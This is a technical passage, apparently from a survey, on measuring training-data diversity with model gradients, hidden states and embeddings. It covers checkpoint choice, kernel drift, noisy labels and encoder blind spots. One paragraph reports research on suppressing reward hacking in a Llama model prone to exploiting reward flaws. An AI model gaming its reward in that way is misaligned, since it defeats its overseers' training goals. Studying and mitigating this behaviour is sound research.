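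Some of the signal appears to be specific to the model being trained. NovelSum's correlations were highest when it used that model's own hidden states, and in the Iprox tests the target models selected better data than existing smaller models from the same families. These advantages were modest. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) found no consistent advantage to using the target model's own influence rankings to choose which examples to rewrite. Rankings from a one-billion-parameter model sometimes had a stronger effect and sometimes a weaker one.

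Average correlations measure the model-specific part poorly, because two models will give similar results for most datasets. A more informative experiment would find pairs of subsets that the proxy and the target rank in opposite orders, train the target on each subset, and count how often the one ranked higher using the target's own gradients produced the better model. If that happened only about half the time, there would be little reason to compute the target's gradients.

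## Which checkpoint to measure at, when the model's sense of similarity changes

A curator who measures diversity with the target model's own gradients also has to choose which checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved during training) to compute them at. Gradients depend on the weights, which change during training, so the same dataset can get a different diversity score a few hundred steps later.

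### One pair of examples at two checkpoints

Suppose the solutions to two math problems, A and B, open with the same stock phrase and then use different methods. For simplicity, each gradient has three entries: the model's remaining error on the phrase, on A's method and on B's method.

| | A's gradient | B's gradient | Inner product | Cosine | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | (0.9, 0.3, 0) | (0.9, 0, 0.3) | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.22 |
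| After training on A | (0.09, 0.03, 0) | (0.09, 0, 0.3) | 0.0081 | 0.27 | 1.93 |

Training on A has cut both of A's errors to a tenth. It has also cut B's error on the phrase, because A and B share that phrase, but the model still hasn't learned B's method.

A's gradient is now ten times shorter but points the same way as before, so scaling it to length one removes the change. B's gradient used to point mainly towards the phrase and now points mainly towards B's method, and scaling does not remove that change in direction. The pair has gone from about 1.2 effective examples to about 1.9, although neither text has changed.

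Each score is correct for the model at the moment it was measured. Before training, the model would mostly learn the phrase from either example, so the two are nearly interchangeable. Afterwards, it can still learn something from B that it can't learn from A.

### A fixed kernel with changing errors

The theory of how similarity changes during training uses the neural tangent kernel (NTK). This is a kernel matrix built from the gradients of the model's outputs instead of its loss. For inputs x and x′ and an output f, each entry is

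K(x, x′) = ⟨∇f(x), ∇f(x′)⟩.

For an infinitely wide network with suitably scaled random weights and a small learning rate, this kernel stays constant throughout training. The network then behaves like its linearisation around the starting weights w₀:

f(w) ≈ f(w₀) + ∇f(w₀) · (w − w₀).

If language models behaved like this, every checkpoint would give the same NTK. The choice of checkpoint then wouldn't matter for a measure built on output gradients, but it could still matter for one built on loss gradients.

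By the chain rule, the loss gradient is the output gradient multiplied by the error. In the linear reward model for preference pairs, normalising the gradient removes the error, so the normalised gradients stay fixed as long as the features do.

A language model, however, has one output for every token in the vocabulary at every position, and the errors determine how the output gradients combine. In the example of A and B, changes in the errors moved the cosine from 0.90 to 0.27 even though the output gradients stayed the same, so a stable NTK doesn't guarantee a stable diversity score.

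### How far the kernel moves during training

The early measurements come from image classifiers that started from random weights. Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, compared the kernels K and K′ from two points in training using the distance

1 − ⟨K, K′⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖K′‖).

This is one minus the cosine between the two tables, treated as long vectors. In a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR, a collection of small labelled photographs, the kernel changed rapidly for two or three epochs and then drifted slowly and steadily. The same pattern appeared with a constant learning rate, so the slowdown wasn't just a result of smaller training steps.

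To test whether the kernel's movement mattered, Fort and colleagues froze it at different epochs and continued with linearised training. Freezing it after three or four epochs gave less than a third of the initial kernel's error. A frozen kernel matched ordinary training only if it came from epoch 30 to 90 of a 200-epoch run.

A pretrained language model is long past this early stage, so its kernel might change less. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) tested this on RoBERTa-base, a small model that predicts missing words. They fine-tuned it on 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class, and repeated each test on five samples of the data. On eight of the tasks, fine-tuning consistently behaved as if the kernel were fixed.

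This behaviour depended on presenting the task as a missing-word problem like those in pretraining. On some tasks, the fixed kernel's predictions came within 3 points of fine-tuning when such a prompt was used, but fell as much as 16 points short without one. Malladi and colleagues explain that a model needs to change only slightly to learn a task it can already nearly do. If so, the choice of checkpoint should matter most when the model is learning something unfamiliar.

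Their criterion for fixed features was lenient, though. It allowed kernel entries to change by up to twice their original size on average, so an entry could triple and still count as fixed. They set these thresholds by hand and advise readers to look at the underlying figures.

### Conflicting results on newer models

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*, found that the kernel changed very little when they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B with LoRA on financial, medical, legal and psychological tasks. They compared the kernel after each of ten epochs with the initial one, and 78 of the 80 average cosines they report were above 0.99. When they trained all the weights on the financial task, the lowest cosine across four models was 0.985.

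A further check used the initial kernel to make predictions without fine-tuning the model. These predictions were 71.6% accurate on finance, compared with 77.3% for fine-tuning. On the legal and psychological tasks, they were slightly more accurate than fine-tuning.

Two kernel matrices can have a high cosine even when the similarities between examples have changed a lot. Suppose that among 100 examples, half the pairs have a gradient similarity of 0.9 and half have 0.7. If training randomly reshuffled which pairs were more similar, the cosine between the old and new matrices would still be about 0.985, because the similarity that all the pairs share dominates the comparison. Correlating the pairwise similarities before and after training would be more informative for a curator who wants to find near-duplicates.

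The choice of outputs is another weakness. To save computation, Wang and colleagues approximate the kernel with the gradient of the sum of all the token scores. Adding the same amount to every score changes this sum but leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so the sum tracks a direction of change that doesn't affect the predictions. They find a rank correlation of at least 0.95 between this approximation and the full kernel, but neither includes the errors.

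In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) computed the kernel on 256 examples with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and measured the relative change in each entry after training. The changes were close to zero after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, but much larger and more varied after supervised fine-tuning.

They also compared publicly released models with linearised versions of themselves, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models make identical predictions. The divergence was 12.7 and 17.9 for two supervised models, but only 0.04 to 0.13 for four models trained by reinforcement learning. The supervised model at 17.9 and the reinforcement learning model at 0.04 started from the same Qwen3 8B base, so the starting model can't explain the gap, but their training data differed as well as their training method.

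The two studies may disagree partly because they measure different things. If every kernel entry triples, the cosine between the old and new kernels stays at 1, but the relative change is 2. The amount of training probably matters too, because adapting an instruction-tuned model to a narrow task requires less change than turning a base model into a reasoning model.

Nguyen and colleagues compared the main directions of each layer's activations before and after training and found that hidden states also moved more under supervised fine-tuning. Anyone measuring diversity with hidden states therefore has to choose a checkpoint too.

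The training method can limit the drift. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that explicitly favouring solutions close to the pretrained model keeps fine-tuning closer to its linearisation. Reinforcement learning seems to stay close to the pretrained model without this, but the model writes its own training responses, so the dataset changes during training even if the kernel does not.

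### Four choices of checkpoint

Existing methods handle the problem in four ways.

| Checkpoint | Used by | Gradients per candidate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched base model | LDD | One | Gradients may mostly reflect the format of a response |
| Ready-made instruction-tuned model | G-Vendi | One | The model has a different training history from the target |
| Several points in a warm-up run | LESS, TAGCOS | One per checkpoint, four in LESS | The model has already trained on some of the candidates |
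| Current model, measured repeatedly | GRAD-MATCH, CoLM, GREATS | One at each measurement | No score is available before training starts |

If the base model is the one to be fine-tuned, measuring on it before any training describes the start of training exactly. In the LDD study, measurements from the base model's gradients correlated well with results across nine instruction datasets, so warm-up isn't always necessary. But a base model may not yet answer instructions in the expected form, and then even very different examples would first teach it that same form.

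An instruction-tuned model has already learned that form, so its gradients may depend more on the content. This could explain why G-Vendi predicted performance better with the instruction-tuned Qwen proxy than with the base version, though nobody has looked at what the two sets of gradients contain.

Warm-up training moves the target model past this stage. Xia and colleagues found that LESS selected worse data without it. Their results also suggest that a longer warm-up helps a little. On Llama 2 7B, LESS averaged 49.3 over three benchmarks with warm-up on 5% of the pool and 50.5 with warm-up on the whole pool. Warm-up on the whole pool takes as much training as the selection is meant to avoid, so this result is more useful as a test than as a practical method.

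TAGCOS gives evidence in the other direction. The method did worse when Zhang and colleagues included checkpoints from after the warm-up run had converged, though the drop was small enough that it could be due to chance. By then the model had made several passes over the same small sample, so its errors on those examples would be unusually small, while its errors on the rest of the pool would have changed less. The two results are compatible if seeing more of the pool helps but repeating the same part doesn't.

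Warm-up made almost no difference in NTK-Selector, the selection method that Wang and colleagues built on their kernel. When the method chose 9,000 general examples to add to 1,000 from each domain, Llama 3 8B Instruct averaged 76.6 over eight tasks with warm-up and 76.3 without it. This ablation concerns the first stage, which filters the candidates by hidden states, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the checkpoint used for gradients. The starting model had also been instruction-tuned, which may have reduced the effect of warm-up.

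LESS also needs warm-up to collect Adam's gradient history, which it uses to reproduce the optimiser's updates. In *GIST*, Min, Huang and colleagues (2026) remove this second reason for warm-up by replacing that history with the main directions of the target examples' gradients. They report that GIST matches or beats the best earlier method in a quarter of the computing time. Their derivation still holds the weights fixed at the current step, so the scores are specific to one checkpoint.

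### Combining checkpoints or removing the errors

LESS adds up similarities from four checkpoints, so its score reflects more than one stage of learning. A diversity measure could similarly average the kernel matrices from several checkpoints. For A and B, the average of the two cosines is about 0.59, which gives a Vendi score of about 1.67 and treats the pair as partly redundant over the whole run. G-Vendi and LDD each use a single checkpoint, so their results don't show whether averaging would predict performance better.

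Another option is to leave out the errors and use output gradients, as NTK-Selector does. On Llama it averaged 76.6, against 74.3 for random selection, 73.9 for loss gradients and 74.8 for LESS. It also did best on Qwen3 8B, with 78.6 against 76.1 for loss gradients. But NTK-Selector first narrows the pool using hidden states, and LESS had a warm-up on only 0.1% of the candidates, so the comparison doesn't show that removing the errors caused the gain.

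Removing the errors also discards information about which answer is correct and whether the model already knows it. A score based on output gradients alone may change less during training because it is less sensitive to what the model has learned.

### Measuring again during training

Measuring repeatedly during training avoids having to guess which stage matters. In the example of A and B, such a method could treat B as redundant at first and select it later, once the model has learned the phrase.

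The published results don't isolate the advantage of using fresh gradients. Most of CoLM's improvement came from protecting small data sources, and the tests of GREATS that used fresh gradients had different data and models from those that used the starting model's gradients. A proper test would compare the two kinds of gradients while keeping the candidates and selection rule the same.

CoLM and GREATS choose examples only within each batch. If a batch contains 128 examples and the method keeps 64, it compares those 128 with each other but not with the rest of the pool. So even with fresh gradients, it can't detect that the same kind of example appears in every batch. Fresh gradients also come too late for a curator deciding which dataset to buy or generate.

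### Whether rankings of whole datasets survive the drift

Jung and colleagues use a single ready-made checkpoint because G-Vendi measures only how much the training examples differ from one another, and they found that gradients from such a checkpoint work well enough for this. They accept that warm-up and several checkpoints may give a more accurate estimate of an example's influence on a particular target.

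There are two reasons to expect dataset rankings to be more robust than scores for single examples. Random changes in individual similarities partly cancel across a dataset, as a proxy's errors do. A ranking also stays the same if training raises all the datasets' scores by a similar amount.

Both arguments fail when training changes a whole type of similarity at once. Suppose dataset X contains solutions A and B, which open with the same phrase but use different methods. Dataset Y contains two solutions that open with different phrases but use the same method. The errors start at 0.9 on the phrases and 0.3 on the methods, and training reduces all the phrase errors to 0.09.

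| Dataset | Opening phrases | Methods | Vendi score before | Vendi score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | Same | Different | 1.22 | 1.99 |
| Y | Different | Same | 1.99 | 1.19 |

The ranking reverses, and larger datasets wouldn't prevent this, because every example changes in the same way. A curator would choose the dataset with varied phrasing if they measured at the start, but the one with varied methods if they measured later.

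The closest test on real data is the comparison of the two Qwen proxies, since a base model and its instruction-tuned version are effectively two checkpoints of one model. Their G-Vendi rankings of the datasets agreed fairly well but not perfectly. This is only one pair of checkpoints, and the developer's full instruction-tuning process probably changed the model more than a typical fine-tuning run would.

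Dataset rankings plausibly tolerate drift better than individual similarities do, but no published study appears to have tested this by scoring the same datasets at several points in one run and comparing how much the rankings and similarities changed. Such a test would take little computation with the 10,000-example subsets that Jung and colleagues built, because the performance results already exist and a small model could score all the subsets at each checkpoint.

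## Behaviours the model does not yet represent

A model's gradients and hidden states can only reflect distinctions the model has already learned. If it doesn't yet distinguish two kinds of example, a diversity measure based on that model may count one kind as redundant. A curator who relies on the score could then discard examples that could have taught the model the distinction.

### Two kinds of request with one gradient

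Suppose a dataset teaches a model to refuse requests for help writing phishing emails and requests for help finding a stranger's home address. Before fine-tuning, the model represents both only as requests for practical help, so their hidden states are identical. It also gives the refusal the same low probability in both cases, so the prediction errors are identical too. In the last layer, gradient similarity is error similarity times hidden-state similarity, or 1 × 1 = 1, so the Vendi score is 1. If the model later learns features that separate the requests completely, the hidden-state similarity falls to 0 and the score rises to 2.

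The first score is correct for the next training step. Because the hidden states are identical, a last-layer step on a phishing example makes the model more likely to refuse both phishing and address requests, by the same amount. But if the curator keeps only the phishing examples and the hidden states later diverge, the model may stop refusing address requests, because none of the remaining examples train it to refuse them.

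If the two kinds of example require different answers, their gradients differ even when their hidden states don't. The table assumes one-token answers and a model that assigns equal probability to a few tokens.

| Hidden states | Correct answers | Cosine between gradients | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Same | 1 | 1 |
| Identical | Different, two likely tokens | −1 | 1 |
| Identical | Different, four likely tokens | −1/3 | 1.89 |
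| Perpendicular | Same | 0 | 2 |

When only two tokens are likely, their gradients are exact opposites, and G-Vendi counts opposite gradients as duplicates. It could therefore miss the difference at the token where a refusal and a helpful response diverge, although log determinant distance would detect it. Longer answers also make the difference easier to detect, because the hidden states differ once the responses do.

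Gradients from the whole model are less likely to coincide, because different texts give the early layers different inputs. Suppose the early layers account for a tenth of the squared length of each of two gradients, and those parts are perpendicular while the rest is identical. The cosine is then 0.9 and the Vendi score about 1.22. But paraphrases of a single request would also differ in the early layers, so this small increase from 1 is weak evidence that the model distinguishes two kinds of request.

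No published experiment appears to have tested this objection by adding a behaviour that the model couldn't represent and checking whether a gradient measure missed it. The CoLM results give it some indirect support, since hidden states from a model already fine-tuned on the task grouped examples better than those from a model that wasn't. For low-resource languages, the closest evidence is from TydiQA, where some gradient methods did well and one did very badly, but none of those studies varied the model's proficiency in a language.

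### When noise looks like variety

The opposite error is to give a high diversity score to data from which the model learns nothing useful. Peng and Jin (2025), in *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, compared the gradients of clean and randomly corrupted examples at the start of training. The average cosine was 0.52 for pairs of clean examples, and about 0.001 both for pairs of corrupted examples and for mixed pairs.

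These figures imply a large effect on the Vendi score. If every pair had the average cosine, 100 clean examples would score about 18 and 100 corrupted ones about 100. Replacing half of the clean examples with corrupted ones would raise the score from 18 to about 50. But this is an extreme case, because the model was untrained and the corruption was random. Peng and Jin point out that a systematic mistake, such as always labelling wolves as huskies, pushes the model in one direction. Such mistakes would look repetitive instead of diverse.

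Noise also makes gradients longer. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) derives the effect for a two-class classifier whose predicted probability q is correct. If a share η of the labels is flipped, the expected squared length of the gradient is proportional to

(1 − 4η) q(1 − q) + η.

For q = 0.99, flipping a tenth of the labels raises this from about 0.01 to about 0.11. Scaling the gradients to length one removes the extra length but leaves the unusual direction. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) examined models that had fitted 99–100% of their wrong labels, so the loss no longer revealed the errors. The pattern of the normalised gradient still separated wrong labels from right ones with an AUC of 0.94 to 0.96.

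A reinforcement learning experiment suggests how this could affect selection. In *GradAlign*, Yang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics problems after replacing the rewards for half of them with coin flips, then counted how many corrupted problems each method selected.

| Selection method | Corrupted at the start | Corrupted after 100 steps | Average test score |
|---|---|---|---|
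| Random | 50.0% | 50.0% | 37.2 |
| Success rate closest to 50% | 81.8% | 87.1% | 15.2 |
| Gradients similar to those of other training problems | 33.5% | 47.5% | 39.1 |
| Gradients similar to those of a trusted validation set | 17.8% | 29.9% | 44.4 |

At first, choosing problems with similar gradients avoided many of the corrupted ones. Choosing problems with dissimilar gradients would therefore probably have selected more of them, but Yang and colleagues did not test a diversity measure. Most of the benefit of similarity had disappeared by step 100, while the trusted validation set continued to help.

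Mislabelled examples don't always have unusual gradients. In arithmetic tasks, *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) found that the gradients of mislabelled examples could align more closely with the full batch's gradient than those of correct examples. The model could then learn the wrong labels first.

Some noisy data may be useful. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tested ways to suppress reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a reward) in a version of Llama 3.1 8B prone to it. Mixing in labels from a weaker base model increased the average reduction in reward hacking from 19.5% to 39.0%, while mixing in labels from a stronger 70B model lowered that reduction from 24.9% to 2.4%. The paper suggests that the weaker model's labels added useful diversity and that the stronger model's labels may have been a poor match for the model being trained, but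 the result doesn't show which explanation is right.

### What external encoders miss

An external encoder avoids the target model's blind spots but has its own. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether common diversity measures can tell when two correct solutions to a mathematics problem use different approaches (*Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*). They counted approaches as different if the solutions used different mathematical tools, set the problem up differently or viewed it differently, for instance with coordinates instead of pure geometry.

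Researchers collected 80 pairs of solutions to 20 problems, and two annotators judged each pair. The annotators agreed on 80% of the pairs, and the researchers settled the rest. Neither embedding distance nor the overlap of two-word sequences reliably matched these judgments. In one example, two solutions that used the same method were farther apart by both measures than two that used different methods but similar notation.

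Lee and colleagues traced the errors to two causes. The first was that solutions to the same problem share a lot of material, such as restated conditions and common first steps, and both measures did worse when they shared more. The second was that even small changes in wording or notation could push two solutions with the same approach farther apart than two with different approaches.

For a larger test, GPT-5.2 grouped solutions to 469 problems by approach, matching the human labels 85% of the time. Each measure then scored sets of four solutions, to test whether sets with more approaches scored higher. The measures were good at distinguishing sets with one approach from sets with two, but much worse at distinguishing two from three or three from four. This happened with the main encoder, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, and with two other general-purpose encoders and two designed for code.

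The embedding scores for whole sets used mean pairwise distance, which also did poorly in EmbDivBench, so a better formula might help. But the formula isn't the only problem, because embedding distance was still the weakest of the three measures when the researchers compared individual pairs, behind the overlap of two-word sequences.

The study didn't test gradients or hidden states from the model being trained, so it doesn't show that they would do better. Gradients might handle shared material well, because a model that already predicts the standard opening steps makes only small errors on them. Unusual phrasing could still distort the measurement, since it produces large errors. In a small experiment by Zheng and colleagues, vectors built partly from gradients distinguished methods on six problems. Applying gradients to the 80 labelled pairs would be a stronger test and would take very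 little computation.

Text length is a problem for both embedding and gradient measures. Su and colleagues limited one of their tests to passages of 201 to 300 characters to keep long texts from distorting the embedding measures. *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities* (2025) suggests that averaging over tokens may bias a gradient's direction as well as its magnitude.

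### Combining measures and adding labels

One remedy is to combine internal and external similarities. If the phishing and address requests have a cosine of 1 in the model's space and 0.2 in an encoder's, averaging the two gives 0.6 and a Vendi score of about 1.65. The combined measure distinguishes the two requests, which the model's space does not, but it also counts some diversity in rewordings that the model correctly represents as duplicates.

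*Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026) combines gradient and semantic rankings because gradient-only selection can be sensitive to wording. It also looks for layers that remain influential when the prompt is reworded. But the method selects data for a known task, so it doesn't test whether a combined diversity score finds behaviours the model doesn't yet represent.

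Human-made category labels solve the problem more directly, because a curator can reserve space for each category even if the model doesn't yet represent the differences between them. CoLM's gains from protecting small labelled sources suggest this can work. But labels only cover distinctions that someone has thought of, and people may disagree about the labels. In the study of mathematical approaches, annotators agreed on 91% of the intermediate algebra pairs but only 67% in geometry and in counting and probability.

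Language models can apply labels at a larger scale, but the labels become less reliable if training optimises for them. Lee and colleagues used a Qwen model as a judge to reward Qwen2.5-3B for solving problems with different approaches. After this training, 16 correct solutions covered an average of 1.43 approaches, compared with 1.79 after training for correctness alone, according to GPT-5.2, which was not used in training. The trained model had learned to produce differences that the Qwen judge counted but GPT-5.2 didn't. A curator who generates data until a score based on model-applied labels rises could have the same problem.

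### Removing noise without removing rare data

Quality filters can reduce noise, but they can't reveal a distinction the model has missed. The survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) describes a representative approach that filters data by one criterion, such as quality, and then by another, such as diversity. Combining quality and gradient diversity worked better than using either alone in the *Spokes* pretraining study.

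A filter meant to remove bad examples may also remove unfamiliar ones. For PrismMath, Jung and colleagues kept a problem if at least two of three generated answers agreed. If the model's wrong answers never agree with each other, this rule keeps about 97% of the problems that the model solves correctly 90% of the time, but only about 22% of those it solves 30% of the time. It therefore removes many valid problems that are hard for the model.

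*Every Batch Is Its Own Validation Set* shows the same trade-off in practice. Its method gives more weight to examples whose gradients agree with the rest of their batch. The researchers inspected 500 of the lowest-weighted MMLU examples. Most were wrong, malformed or near-duplicates, but 19% were correct and well formed. When MMLU dominated the training data, the method also gave too little weight to the smaller set of mathematics problems, and results on mathematics and code got worse.

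The filter can compare examples with a trusted set instead of with the majority of the data. *Holdout-Loss-Based Data Selection for LLM Finetuning via In-Context Learning* (2025) used a trusted set to reweight mathematics data containing deliberately corrupted solutions. The resulting model performed nearly as well as one trained on the original clean data. This is direct evidence that the approach can handle noise, but a trusted set protects a rare behaviour only if it includes examples of that behaviour.

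*Data Quality Enhancement on the Basis of Diversity with Large Language Models* (2024) tries to separate new examples from noisy ones in text classification. It trains a model on a varied subset, then examines the model's mistakes on the remaining data. If the text most similar to a misclassified example has the same label and was also left out of training, the method treats the example as new rather than noisy. This rule is sensible when a behaviour appears several times, but it can't verify an example with no close neighbours.

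### A larger proxy or a later checkpoint

A more capable proxy may already represent a distinction that the target hasn't learned. The G-Vendi comparison, in which an untuned proxy did worse than two tuned ones, covered only small models. Nobody appears to have tested whether a much larger proxy finds useful examples that a small one misses.

A larger proxy could also reward distinctions that the target can't use. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned one version of Qwen3-4B on responses that each solved a problem by three different methods, and another on responses that presented the same method three times. When asked for three solutions, the version trained on different methods was 11.7 points more accurate on problems where the original model could carry out the alternative approaches. On 30 problems whose alternatives only a stronger model could carry out, the gain was 3.5 points, with a 95%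 interval that included zero. The comparison is between test problems, not training examples, so it only suggests that training data beyond a model's current abilities may be less useful.

Measuring diversity again after some training keeps the score tied to the target model and gives that model a chance to learn the missing features. Existing methods that remeasure have improved selection in some settings, but their tests don't show whether they recover behaviours that the first measurement missed. Recovery also depends on which examples the model trains on between measurements. If a million-example pool contains 200 examples of a rare behaviour, warm-up training on a random 5% of the pool includes only about ten of them, which may be too few to learn from.

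Training on a small sample could also help distinguish a new behaviour from noise. Training on some examples of a real behaviour should lower the model's loss on other examples of it, whereas learning some random labels does not help the model predict others. An experiment could add examples of an invented rule and examples with random labels to a dataset, train on a few of each, and measure the loss and gradient diversity of the remaining examples before and after.
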